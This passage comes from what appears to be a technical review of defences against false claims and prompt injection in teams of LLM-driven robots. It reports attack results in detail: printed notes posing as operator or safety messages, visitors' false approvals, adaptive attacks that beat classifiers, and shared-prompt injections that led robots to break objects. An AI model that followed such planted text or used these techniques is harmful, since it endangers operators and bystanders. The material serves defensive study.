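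For a robot team, though, the most serious problem is that a false claim may contain no instruction to detect. A classifier that sees only the text must give a true approval and an identically worded false one the same score, so it can block the false one only by blocking the true one too. The AgentDojo injections all try to make the agent take some action. The detection rates in the table are therefore an upper limit for detecting injected instructions, which a claim-based attack may not need to include.

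Zhao and colleagues reduced attack success to zero with a defence that began with an input filter and interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. But the filter only raised warnings, and a second program decided which actions could go ahead, using rules chosen for the attacks in the test. The result therefore provides little evidence about filtering at the entry.

### Marking outside text as data

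Marking is meant to separate instructions from data, which a prompt does not do by itself. The software puts markers around all text from outside and uses the prompt to instruct the model to treat the marked text as information, never as an order. Some versions also repeat the real task after the outside text, so that the model is less likely to stray from it.

An attacker who knows the markers can imitate them, so some systems generate new ones for each request. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* tested this approach on 16 attacks. For the two where it helped most, the attack success rate fell from 88% to 38% and from 87% to 13%. The approach added at most a few milliseconds of delay.

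Marking requires the software to identify which text came from outside, and the group-chat failure shows that it may fail to do so. Marking also shares the classifiers' weakness, because a claim is already data, not an instruction. If the door robot's model reads between two markers that a crate has been approved, it can follow its prompt by treating the sentence as information and still pass it on. The markers also disappear when the model writes a new message in its own words, unless the software adds the source again.

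### Attackers who adapt

Most of the figures so far come from fixed attacks, which researchers wrote in advance and ran unchanged. An adaptive attacker sees an attempt fail, revises it and tries again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences this way. Two marking methods let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded 71% of the time against the classifier PIGuard and more than 90% of the time against three other classifiers. Many of the successful attacks didn't look harmful, so a classifier couldn't have caught them without also blocking a lot of ordinary text.

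The automated search received the classifier's confidence score after every attempt, an advantage a visitor wouldn't have. But the researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people, with only limited feedback, collectively beat every defence.

Later work supports the same conclusion. *MUZZLE* (2026) collected injections that an automated attacker had found while probing web-browsing agents, and ran existing classifiers on them afterwards. The better classifiers caught up to 60% of the injections when shown only the injected text, and generally fewer when the text was part of a page. One classifier blocked over 98% of harmless pages. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) includes a test in which the attacker revises an injection after each failure, which is closer to what an entry check has to withstand.

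Persistence helps even an attacker without much skill. If a filter misses one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why the robot should stop and call a member of staff after blocking a few messages from the same person. A robot in a building has an advantage over a website, because someone may notice a visitor who keeps trying for twenty minutes.

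Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against opportunistic attackers. That seems right for a warehouse, where most attackers will probably be bored or curious. This supports installing a filter but gives little reason to remove a later check.

### Text that the camera reads

A robot that reads signs accepts text from anyone who can print one. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put printed notes on a table next to coloured baskets, photographed the scene and asked three models to plan where a robot arm should place a piece of fruit. The arm didn't move in these tests. The attacker got the desired plan from Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4% of the time and from GPT-4o 27.0% of the time, but from Qwen3-VL-32B only 5.0% of the time.

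Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as messages from an operator, a control system or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had worded the task. A false claim can enter through the camera as easily as an instruction. One of these notes contained no instruction, only a false report that the correct basket was out of use, and it worked in 89% of trials with GPT-4o and 82% with Gemini, but only 3% with Qwen.

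Attacks succeeded more often when the operator's command included the full sorting rule. The success rate was 31.8% for GPT-4o and 41.2% for Gemini, compared with 19.2% and 21.3% with the shortest command. Notes meant to replace the sorting rule worked only when the command contained one.

In nearly every successful attack, the model mentioned the note in its explanation. The success rate therefore splits into two parts:

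attack success ≈ (share of trials in which the model mentions the note) × (share of those in which it complies)

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and complied in 76.7% of those, or about 27% of all trials. Qwen mentioned it in 24.2% and complied in 20.7% of those, or about 5% overall. Much of GPT-4o's apparent resistance was inattention, which a more prominent sign might overcome.

The researchers then tried three defences. A prompt instruction to ignore text in the scene cut attack success to 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen, but only to 6.7% for GPT-4o. Even with this instruction, GPT-4o accepted the false out-of-use notice every time the command included the full sorting rule. It also followed a plain prohibition every time, so the failure wasn't limited to claims. When the same model checked the plan in a separate call, attacks still succeeded 4.1% of the time for GPT-4o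 and 2.9% for Gemini, but never for Qwen. Masking, in which software finds all the text in the image and paints over it, stopped every attack on all three models.

Masking didn't hurt performance in this experiment because sorting fruit doesn't require reading. But a warehouse robot has to read crate labels to be useful, and it is dangerous for any robot to miss written warnings. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give the example of a sign telling a vehicle to turn right, which could lead it around a roadblock or off a cliff. The words are the same in both cases and don't show who put them there.

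The remedy uses three models. One lists the text in the image, another judges whether the robot should follow that text or the user, and the last makes the plan. With GPT-5, the rate at which plans followed helpful text rose from 3.7% to 97.0%, and plans still followed no misleading text. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 9.3% to 98.0% for helpful text and fell from 11.5% to 3.3% for misleading text. Without the judge, six of the seven models tested followed misleading text more often than they did with no defence, while GPT-4o followed it less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 5.5% to 36.0% when it received only the list of text. This result matters because many robot systems convert what the camera sees into words before prompting the planner. However, the judge relies only on the scene and the request, so it would presumably accept a believable false notice.

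*QuISE* (2026) proposes changing the meaning of misleading text in an image instead of masking it. The method is based on the observation that text sways a model's answer largely according to how relevant it is to the question. Text can mislead a model without containing an instruction. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), on household robots, describes how printed words can change what a recognition model takes an object to be. It cites a test of 99 models in which misleading labels lowered accuracy by an average of 26%. For crates, the safer design is to read only an identity number from the label and look up everything else in the warehouse records.

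### Limiting what the entry robot can pass on

The remaining option is to limit what the entry robot can do with a false claim, since it will sometimes accept one. Ordinary program code restricts the robot to a fixed set of message types for information from outside, such as a visitor's request or a reported hazard. The set excludes approvals, clearances and completed inspections. The model chooses a type and fills in the crate number and location, and the code records that the source was a visitor. If the model tries to send an approval, the code blocks it.

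Huang and colleagues recommend something close to this. Their teams sent observations, suggestions, progress reports and approvals through one channel in everyday language, and a receiving model could treat a weak statement as authoritative. They propose labelling every claim with its type, source and supporting evidence. There appear to be no measurements of what such a limit achieves at the entry alone, so the case for it is based on reasoning. That reasoning is fairly strong, because the code can reject a visitor's approval without having to determine whether it is true.

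This defence can fail if a message includes a free-text field, because the model could write "approved by the supervisor" inside a visitor's request and the next robot might act on it. The code also has to identify which of the robot's messages derive from outside content, which is hard when a visitor's words and the robot's own observations are in the same prompt. One solution is to run two separate copies of the model. The copy that talks to visitors can send only the limited message types, and the copy that handles the robot's own work never receives the visitor's words.

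Some harm would still get through. The list has to include hazard reports, since a team needs to hear about real hazards, so a visitor could halt the robots with a false one, though they would at least be stationary.

### What a check at the entry is worth

A single check at the entry can protect the whole team. In the earlier calculation for the crate team, the door robot passed on 80% of false claims, and 30% of attacked runs ended in a forbidden transfer. A check that cut that pass rate to 8% would reduce the violation rate to 3%, with no change to the carriers or the planner. It would also act before any robot had stored the claim, leaving nothing to clean up afterwards. Rules, markers and small classifiers all need little enough computation to run on every message.

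This argument holds only if outside content enters at one place, but any robot that can read text through a camera is also an entry point. A carrier that reads crate labels, for example, takes in printed text even if no visitor can speak to it. Every robot that can read should therefore have checks on camera text, so defending at entry takes more checks than it first appears.

The entry robot is also badly placed to judge, since it usually knows less about the job than the robot doing it. When it is unsure, it can only guess or refuse, and refusing turns away drivers, contractors and customers who have good reasons to talk to it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested eight defences for software agents and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. The filters that worked on text were fast but failed against more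 sophisticated attacks. The survey also found that many defences score well because they withhold outside information, and that common tests don't penalise this because their tasks can be done without that information. An entry robot needs outside information to do its job, so a filter that stopped it from relaying anything would score well on security but make the robot useless.

Finally, some content passes the entry check and does damage later. Brodt and colleagues describe injections that lie dormant in an application's context until a harmless event, such as the user saying thanks, sets them off. They argue that people who expect an accurate enough classifier to solve prompt injection underestimate how many stages an attack can have.

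### The crate at the door

In the crate example, the five options would probably handle the visitor's false approval and the supervisor's genuine one as follows.

| Measure at the door robot | A visitor's false approval | The supervisor's genuine spoken approval |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker authentication, with approvals reserved for the supervisor | Does not count as an approval | Passes |
| Prompt rule against moving unapproved crates | Passes, because it appears to satisfy the rule | Passes |
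| Injection classifier | Passes, because it contains no instruction | Passes |
| Marking as data | Passes as information | Passes as information |
| Limited message types | Becomes a visitor's request | Becomes a request, and the supervisor still has to enter the release |

Limiting the message types looks like the best choice here. It adds almost no work for the site, because its rules already require the supervisor to enter a release in the warehouse records. The door robot can politely and truthfully tell the visitor that it has passed on the request. Authentication is a useful addition if the supervisor often works through the door robot, and a classifier may stop cruder attempts to give the robot orders.

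A visitor who got past the door could instead stick a false release label on the crate. Carrier 1's camera would read it, and defences installed on the door robot would have no effect.

An inside attacker who controls the door robot can also write to Carrier 1 directly, bypassing the authentication, prompt rules, classifier and markers. The limit on message types can still work if it runs in the message network rather than on the robot itself, since neither of Huang and colleagues' attackers could alter that network. The captured door robot would then be unable to send an approval. The limit would not stop an attacker who had captured Carrier 1, because carriers normally report that a crate is ready to go.

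## Message reuse: checking claims before other robots rely on them

When Carrier 1 reports that a crate is ready to go, it may be a captured robot that is lying, an honest robot repeating what a visitor told it, or a robot that has looked up the release. The wording can be the same in all three cases, so a check at message reuse has to examine what supports the claim before a second robot accepts it, stores it or passes it on.

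Models don't reliably check claims, even when they hold the evidence to do so. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) kept a software agent's evidence fixed and changed only the message it received from another agent. One wrong message made agents abandon up to 32% of their correct answers. In 94% of the cases the researchers examined, the agent switched to the specific wrong answer in the message. The system therefore has to give Carrier 1 access to the release records and also make it use them.

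### The Claim Provenance and Verification Gate

Huang and colleagues built the Claim Provenance and Verification Gate (CPV Gate), software in the message channel that examines each message before the receiving model reads it. It checks messages between robots in peer-to-peer and planner-started teams, and reports to the planner in planner-in-the-loop teams.

For each message *m* with metadata *ξ*, the gate produces four results:

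gate(*m*, *ξ*) = (*a*, *z*, *χ*, *e*)

Here *a* is the decision on how to handle the message, *z* is the verdict, *χ* is the type of claim and *e* points to supporting evidence, if there is any. The evidence can be a robot's local inspection or a planner record that has already passed verification. In the crate example, the four possible verdicts might apply like this:

| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
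| Unverified | The door robot passes on a visitor's word that the crate is approved |
| Needs local check | Carrier 1 reports an intact seal but attaches no inspection |
| Contradictory | A message calls the crate approved, but the warehouse records show no release |
| Verified | The warehouse records contain the supervisor's release |

Huang and colleagues tested the gate in annotate mode. A verified message goes through unchanged. Any other message goes through with a warning in front that the claim is not conclusive evidence of a finished task, a clear area, a permission, an observation or an approval. Even a contradicted message reaches the receiver in full, and the receiving model still decides what to do. The paper describes the gate's inputs and outputs but not the rules that connect them, so a builder would have to write those rules for each type of claim.

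### What the gate achieved

The test used one model, Qwen3, with safety rules in its prompt. It covered both attackers and one task for each type of team, with three runs per condition. Each cell below gives the result without the gate, then with it.

| Team and task | Attacker | Violation rate | Violated slots | Claim repeated by other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer warehouse patrol | Outside | 93.3%, 44.4% | 16, 8 | 44.4%, 50.0% |
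| Peer-to-peer warehouse patrol | Inside | 100%, 55.6% | 15, 10 | 0%, 38.9% |
| Planner-started drone and ground patrol | Outside | 87.5%, 37.5% | 21, 9 | 41.7%, 54.2% |
| Planner-started drone and ground patrol | Inside | 66.7%, 54.2% | 16, 13 | 87.5%, 87.5% |
| Planner-in-the-loop item matching | Outside | 33.3%, 11.1% | 6, 2 | 27.8%, 16.7% |
| Planner-in-the-loop item matching | Inside | 38.9%, 16.7% | 7, 3 | 100%, 94.4% |

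A few lines of warning text cut the average violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6% and the number of violated slots from 81 to 45. That is a large effect for such a small change, but more than a third of attacks still succeeded.

The gate was least effective against the inside attacker in the planner-started patrol, where the violation rate fell from 66.7% to 54.2%. These percentages match 16 and 13 out of 24 attempts, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The gate also marked 37 of the 144 messages in this condition as verified, the highest share in the test, and let them through without a warning. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of these messages were false. If many were, better warnings would not help, and the builder would have to set a stricter standard for evidence.

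In three of the six conditions, robots repeated the claim more often with the gate than without it, yet violations fell. Huang and colleagues explain that a robot may mention a claim without relying on it, for example by telling its teammates that a message describes a zone as clear but that nobody has verified this. The difference between repeating the claim and acting on it was sharpest in the inside attack on the peer-to-peer patrol, where robots without the gate never repeated the claim but acted on it every time.

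An automatic count of repeated claims can mistake a warning about a claim for acceptance of it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents this mistake in a team of travel-planning agents, where the scoring model attributed errors to agents that were only reporting them. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a better test in *From Spark to Fire*, a study of how errors grow when software agents keep reusing each other's text. They count a claim as adopted if the agent's conclusion or action would no longer hold without it. By that test, a robot that says "the door robot reports an approval, which I haven't confirmed" and keeps the crate has not adopted the claim.

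Huang and colleagues report no measurements of the gate in runs without an attacker. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, particularly for the planner-in-the-loop team, where the gate marked none of the 103 messages as verified, so the planner saw a warning on every report. The warnings may have led the planner to look for better evidence, or may just have made it reluctant to change its plan. Only runs with true reports could show which. The overcautious reviewing model in Safin and colleagues' office software shows how much harm such reluctance can do.

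### Sender, source and truth

Who sent a message, where its claim came from and whether the claim is true are three separate questions, but builders often merge them by treating a secure message as trustworthy.

A digital signature can verify a message's sender but not its claims. The sending robot uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the receiver uses this code to confirm that the sender held the key and that nobody altered the text on the way. Suppose a visitor falsely tells the door robot that the crate is approved, and the robot repeats this in a signed message. The signature is valid even though the claim is false. An attacker who has captured a robot can also use its key to sign lies. Signing is still worthwhile because it stops an attacker who only pretends to be a robot in the team.

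Provenance shows where a claim came from. If a message carries a record that the approval came from a visitor at the entrance, Carrier 1 can reject it on that basis alone, because visitors can't approve transfers. Ordinary software has to attach this record, since a model may leave it out. But a visitor who reports a spill in aisle 4 may be right, so a robot should use provenance to decide how much evidence a claim needs, then get that evidence from another source.

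The gate's verdicts in the two patrols show why a builder needs both kinds of check. Under outside attack, the gate marked most messages as unverified because they originated in an outsider's remark. Under inside attack, it marked most as needing a local check because the sender was a genuine teammate and only evidence from the scene could expose the lie. Huang and colleagues conclude that trust should depend on the claim, not the sender.

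The evidence needed depends on the claim. A second robot's camera can confirm whether an aisle is clear, but not whether a supervisor has approved a transfer. The only good evidence of an approval is the record that the supervisor writes to, so the gate should read that record directly instead of accepting a robot's description of it.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that a message can also arrive intact and readable but contain stale information. The supervisor may have released the crate in the morning and withdrawn the release at noon. The signature, source and original approval would still be genuine, but the claim that the crate is released would now be false. The labels that Huang and colleagues propose for each claim would therefore also state its authorisation, scope and freshness. "Aisle 4 is clear" might expire after a minute, while a crate's identity number may stay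 valid for the whole job.

### The price of going to look

Sending a robot to check a claim takes it away from its work. In the mapping task that Anand and Pappas studied, measuring a spot again takes as much effort as measuring a new one, so a team that checked everything would cover far less ground.

Bin Khalid and Min measured this cost for warehouse transport. Teams of 3 to 12 simulated robots received a false report of obstacles that seemed to come from a safety authority. The researchers scored each response by how much extra travel it avoided:

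containment = 1 − (extra travel with this response) ÷ (extra travel if the team believes the report)

A score of 1 means no extra travel, and a negative score means the team would have travelled less if it had believed the lie. All the methods that sent inspectors at once scored below zero in every condition, with scores from −0.05 to −22.1. One of these methods sent only as many inspectors as it needed and stopped the other robots until the inspectors had finished.

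Their own method, Verify-Adapt-Hold, gives each robot one of three roles. Some robots inspect reported obstacles that lie on a robot's route. Robots that would reach an unchecked obstacle too soon take a provisional detour, and the rest keep to their existing plans. The method scored between 0.60 and 1.00 in every condition except one, a team of three in which the report affected every route. There, one robot had to inspect while the other two waited or went round, and the score was −0.65. The crate team also has three robots, so it may not be able to spare one for physical checks.

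Every reported obstacle in these tests was false, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when an obstacle is real. The score also counts only distance. Acting on a false report of an obstacle causes a detour, but acting on a false report that an aisle is clear can cause a collision. A check that scores worse on distance may still be worth making before a robot relies on a teammate's report to enter an aisle.

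### How quickly a claim spreads

Xie and colleagues modelled the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists model a disease. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim after round *t*, *β* the chance that one exposure to a believing teammate convinces it, and *δ* the chance that it drops the claim again. Then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

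where the product runs over all the agents whose messages *i* reads. For teams of software agents that talk freely among themselves, the best fit was *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025. One believing teammate therefore convinces an agent 37% of the time in a round, and two do so 1 − 0.63² = 60% of the time.

A new claim tends to spread if *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ* (the spectral radius of the communication network) measures how densely the messages connect the team. If every robot hears every other, *ρ* is the number of robots minus one, or 2 for the crate team. With the values above, *βρ* is 0.74, about thirty times *δ*. A check that halved *β* would slow the claim but wouldn't stop it. The condition doesn't work for a one-way chain, where *ρ* is zero but the claim still reaches every robot down the line. Nobody appears to have fitted the model to robots, whose cameras and records might make *δ* much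 larger.

How far a false claim spreads also depends on where it enters. In LangGraph, a framework in which a supervising agent directs the others, a false claim infected 100% of the system when researchers planted it with the supervisor, compared with 9.7% when they planted it with a worker. A builder who can run only a few thorough checks should run them on messages from robots that many others listen to.

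Delay makes correction harder. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step of a software job, the agents had built up an average of one round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds by the sixth step. In a robot team, some of that work would be physical, such as crates put in the wrong place.

### Tracking and removing a claim's descendants

Rejecting the original message doesn't help if robots still rely on information derived from it. In the crate example, that information includes the word "cleared" in Carrier 1's memory, Carrier 1's report and the planner's new plan. In 95 failed runs of software agents, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a median of five recorded steps between an error and its visible effect. Typically an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and an action followed.

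Xie and colleagues track a claim's descendants with a lineage graph. Software splits each message into its smallest separate claims, stores each one with its source and time, and links it to the claims that support or contradict it. It then compares every new claim with those already confirmed. A claim that follows from them is marked green and passes, while one that contradicts them is marked red and goes back to its author with the evidence. Any other claim is marked yellow and handled according to one of three settings. The fastest forwards it with an uncertainty tag, the middle one verifies it only if it comes from an influential agent, and the strictest always verifies it. If an agent keeps resubmitting a red claim, the software eventually drops it from the message to prevent an endless loop.

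| Defence | Final results free of the false claim | Usable results free of it | Time per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 92 s |
| Lineage graph, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 150 s |
| Lineage graph, middle setting | 93% | 91% | 180 s |
| Lineage graph, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 218 s |

The fastest setting provides most of the benefit. The strictest uses nearly three times as much text for five more points of protection. These figures come from written tasks, and the verifier had a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A warehouse has something similar for checking approvals, its release records, but has no equivalent for checking whether a floor is wet.

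The lineage graph could also help to clean up afterwards. Once the release records show that the approval was false, software can follow the links from the door robot's message and withdraw each claim derived from it that has no other support. Carrier 1's own observation that the seal is intact would stay, because it never depended on the visitor. The method's weakness is that if a false claim is confirmed, everything that follows from it turns green, so the team should reserve confirmed status for claims with evidence from a sensor or a record.

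Claims stored in memory also need checking. Where robots share one memory through a planner, a single stale entry can mislead all of them. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the storage and reuse of unverified claims among the causes of team-wide errors, and recommends memory hygiene along with provenance. It is safer to delete a claim from storage and build the next prompt from the remaining claims than to tell a model to forget it, because a claim the model is told to forget stays in its context. A copy of the deleted claim can be kept in a log that the models never read. Deletion may do little harm to planning, since Chen and colleagues found that planning worked best when the history left out old conversation.

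### Quarantining a robot

Quarantine isolates the sender instead of checking its claims. *Monitoring LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (2025) describes a method that monitors messages among software agents and changes who can communicate with whom, so that other agents stop receiving a suspect agent's messages. This is quick, but blocking a robot's messages doesn't remove the physical hazard of a heavy machine in an aisle.

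In *RoboRebound*, Gandhi, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a quarantine for robots. Each robot gets two small trusted chips, costing about €3 each. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other between the main computer and the motors and radio. Together they make the robot's log of readings, messages and commands hard to falsify.

Each robot regularly sends this log to its neighbours. A neighbour feeds the recorded inputs into its own copy of the control program and checks whether the outputs match. If they do, it issues a short-lived token. The motor chip requires valid tokens from *f* + 1 other robots, where *f* is the largest number of captured robots the team is meant to withstand, so at least one token must come from an honest robot. Without enough tokens, the chip puts the robot into a safe mode, for example by disconnecting its motors. An attacker therefore has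 only a short time to misuse the robot.

In a simulation with 25 robots, one captured robot sent false positions in its teammates' names and kept the whole group away from its destination. With RoboRebound, the attack briefly disturbed the group, the captured robot shut down, and the others ended up roughly where they would have without an attack. No honest robot went into safe mode in any of the simulations.

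Gandhi and colleagues state that the method doesn't work for nondeterministic controllers, which can give different outputs for the same inputs. This is a serious obstacle for robots run by language models, which usually generate text partly at random. A builder could record the model's answer as an input and audit only the ordinary code around it, but a captured robot could then invent the answer without the audit detecting it.

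Even a perfect audit would miss an outside attack. If the door robot believes a visitor's false claim, it is still running its proper software on genuine inputs, so a replay would give the same false message and the robot would earn its token. The crate team, with three robots, is also too small to withstand one captured robot, because an honest robot needs tokens from two others even if the captured one refuses to issue any, which takes at least four robots.

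Some parts of the design are useful without the audit. A sensor reading certified by a trusted chip is much better evidence for a claim than a robot's description of what it saw, though the smallest chips can't keep up with data-rich sensors such as laser scanners.

For the crate team, a partial quarantine would usually make more sense. If the door robot has passed on two false approvals, its teammates can stop accepting approvals from it but keep receiving its position and hazard reports. The robot only repeated a visitor's lie, and cutting it off completely would leave the entrance unattended.

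### Voting among robots

A vote seems an obvious way to settle a disputed claim. If each of three robots is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3%. But the robots in the crate example aren't independent. All three repeat the visitor's remark, so their vote is worth one remark. Provenance can correct for this by counting sources instead of robots.

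Discussion before the vote doesn't reliably correct misled agents. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that had received false information and started with a wrong answer ended with the right one only 10% to 36% of the time. For Llama-3.3, the rate rose from 15% with two teammates that hadn't received the false information to 36% with four. The other two models showed no such clear gain, so a majority that hasn't been misled can't be relied on to correct a robot that has.

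*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* describes a method in which each agent evaluates and filters its neighbours' messages before revising its own answer. A "Byzantine" agent may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different teammates. The method needs no leader, but its guarantees depend on how well the communication network connects the agents, so they may not hold for three robots in a warehouse with patchy radio.

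Voting works for questions that several robots can check for themselves, such as whether an aisle is blocked. It doesn't work for approvals, because three robots that agree a crate has been released have no more authority to release it than one robot does.

### What distrust costs

A team can resist false claims by refusing to cooperate, but then it loses the benefits of working together. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), Peigne-Lefebvre, Kniejski and colleagues gave software agents general safety instructions or false memories of having handled malicious input safely. Both reduced the spread of malicious instructions but also tended to make the agents worse at working together. The researchers called this loss of cooperation a security tax. The models they tested are now old, but the trade-off remains.

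Xie and colleagues found that guards can keep a false claim out of most final results and still leave few of those results usable. Their adapted version of AGrail, a guardrail that judges whole messages, kept the claim out of 79% of final results on average, but only 11% of tasks ended with a result that was both clean and usable. For a guard on the routes between agents, the figures were 76% and 16%. With one framework and one kind of attack, AGrail kept 89.2% of the results clean but none of them was usable, a failure that measuring only infections would miss.

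### Annotating, holding or deleting

A gate can do three things with a claim it doubts, and they have very different effects on robots that must keep moving.

| Treatment | What the receiving robot gets | Effect on the work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotate | The claim with a warning | Nobody has to wait | The robot acts on the claim anyway |
| Hold | Nothing until a check is complete | Work that depends on the claim waits | Slow checks bring the team to a stop |
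| Delete | Nothing, or a correction | Work continues as if nobody had made the claim | A true warning disappears |

The evidence on annotation is mixed. Warnings roughly halved the violation rate in Huang and colleagues' test. But when Xie and colleagues ran their strictest setting without blocking or returning messages, only 3.1% of results stayed clean, against 2.2% with no defence, and the system used almost five times as much text. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues counted forbidden acts by robots, whereas Xie and colleagues checked finished work for the false claim. Still, a builder shouldn't assume that a robot will respect a warning, particularly where one mistake can do serious harm.

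Holding is safer if the team has something else to do. The hold should cover only the step that depends on the claim, and it needs a deadline and a default. Otherwise an attacker can stop the team by making claims that take a long time to check.

Deletion works best on a small part of a message. When Xie and colleagues stopped splitting messages into separate claims, the share of clean results fell to 40%. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) correct false sentences instead of deleting them. A model checks each sentence and rates its confidence in each error it finds. If an agent's errors add up to more than a set threshold, the system corrects its message and excludes it from the final vote. The other agents see both the correction and the reason for it, which should help them recognise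 the same false claim from another agent.

Across three sets of questions and three models, sentence-level correction raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points. With GPT-5-Nano on common-sense questions, attackers working separately cut the success rate to 16.5%. A rival method that isolates suspicious agents raised it to 34.3%, and sentence-level correction raised it to 64.0%. On logic questions with cooperating attackers, isolation did better, with 52.0% against 41.0% for correction. Correction depends on a checker that can work out the right answer, which is probably harder for a logic puzzle than for a fact.

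No model can tell from general knowledge whether a supervisor approved a crate this morning, so its correction might also be made up. The gate should take corrections from the records or leave the point open. The threshold would also penalise an honest door robot that keeps relaying false claims from visitors, unless the system attributes the errors to the visitors.

How to treat a claim depends mostly on what happens if it is wrong. A hazard report should go through with a warning, since slowing down for an imaginary spill delays a robot by only a few seconds, but not knowing about a real one may cause it to drop its load. A claim that permits something, such as a clearance or an approval, should wait for evidence. If the records contradict a claim, it should not be passed on, and its sender and anyone who has already received it should get the correction.

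In the crate example, the gate would hold the visitor's approval and check the warehouse records for a release. Carrier 1 keeps the crate and moves out of the way if it is blocking an aisle, since the site's rule restricts who carries the crate, not where the carrier stands. Carrier 2 takes another job. If no release appears before the deadline, the claim expires. However, an attacker who has captured Carrier 1 can make the robot put the crate down and drive off without sending a message for the gate to check.

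## Planner feedback: controlling what reports can change

In a planner-in-the-loop team, the visitor's false approval would reach Carrier 1 as an assignment from the planner. Carrier 1's model can object, but its assignments normally come from the planner, and it has no evidence that anything is wrong.

The planner also stops many false claims. It passed on far fewer outside claims than robots in peer-to-peer teams did. How many it stops depends on what evidence the task requires. Huang and colleagues found that when a captured robot sent the false reports, at least 88% of them were acted on or passed on in the patrol task, compared with 39% to 45% in the item-matching task, where decisions needed more structured evidence.

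A false claim that gets through can also affect robots far from the place it describes. In the warehouse simulated by Bin Khalid and Min, software plans routes for one robot after another, reserving floor space for each. If it sends one robot around a falsely reported obstacle, robots whose routes are planned later must avoid that detour, even if they would not have gone near the obstacle.

### When one prompt holds every robot

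Robots that never exchange messages can still affect each other through a shared prompt. *When Prompts Control Robots* tested this on LLaMAR, a planning system for household robots. At each step, a planner model divides the order into subtasks, an actor model chooses an action for every robot, and a verifier model judges which subtasks are finished. By default, one actor call covers the whole team, and its prompt includes every robot's observations.

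The researchers used GPT-4o-mini and AI2-THOR, a household simulator, and gave the robots 30 steps to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in a fridge. They then added text to one robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice in the kitchen, to try to get the robots to break a mug and an egg. Most conditions had only five runs, so a single run changes a rate by 20 percentage points.

| Robot whose observations contained the text | Runs in which teammates did something forbidden | Runs that completed the real task |
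|---|---|---|
| Alice, first of two | Bob 100% | 3 of 5 |
| Bob, second of two | Alice 0% | 0 of 5 |
| Alice, first of three | Bob 60%, Charlie 60% | 2 of 5 |
| Charlie, last of three | Alice 0%, Bob 0% | 4 of 5 |

The text only affected robots that came later in the prompt. A language model reads the whole prompt before it writes the first action, so the researchers can't be quite right when they explain this by saying that the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it reaches the text in Bob's observations. The action counts suggest that the model may simply give extra jobs to robots further down the list. When the text was in Alice's observations, Bob performed an average of 2.0 forbidden actions per run and Alice 0.6. When both robots had the text, Bob performed 7.2 and Alice 2.4. When only Bob had it, Bob performed all 6.6.

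The researchers recommend putting robots that read untrusted text at the end of the list. This adds no overhead and protects the other robots, but it may not reduce the damage. In the two-robot team, the attack broke 80% of the target objects whichever robot had the text, and the order mainly determined which robot broke them.

In 13 of the 30 attacked runs with several robots, the team achieved the attacker's goal and also put all the food in the fridge, so a check on the finished job would have missed the attack. A monitor that watched for forbidden actions would often have flagged Bob, whose observations were clean. Tracing the attack to its source requires a log of whose observations were in the prompt that produced each action.

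### Separate calls for each robot

The researchers then gave each robot its own actor call containing only that robot's observations. When the text was in Alice's observations, the share of runs in which Bob did something forbidden fell from 60% to zero. The team's attack success, the share of target objects broken, fell from 0.90 to 0.50.

The 60% is three runs out of five, and the same shared-call condition had produced 100% in an earlier batch. If separate calls made no difference, all three runs in which Bob misbehaved would still have fallen in the shared group about one time in twelve. With the earlier batch included, Bob misbehaved in eight of ten shared-call runs and none of the five separate-call runs, which makes chance a much less likely explanation. In a three-robot team with separate calls, neither teammate did anything forbidden in five runs.

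Half of the attack's success remained because Alice still followed the text in its own observations. Alice's forbidden actions rose from 0.8 to 4.4 per run, since the model could no longer assign the work to Bob. When both robots had the text, separate calls gave Bob no protection. Separate calls also require one model call per robot at each step. The share of food delivered fell from 80% to 60%, although five runs are too few to show that separate calls caused the drop.

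### Shared memory and the fixed task description

Separate actor calls didn't isolate the robots completely, because they still shared a planner, a verifier, a subtask list and a memory. In three of the five runs, the planner read Alice's observations and added forbidden subtasks to the list in Bob's prompt. The prompt also contained the original order to put the food in the fridge, and Bob followed that order instead every time.

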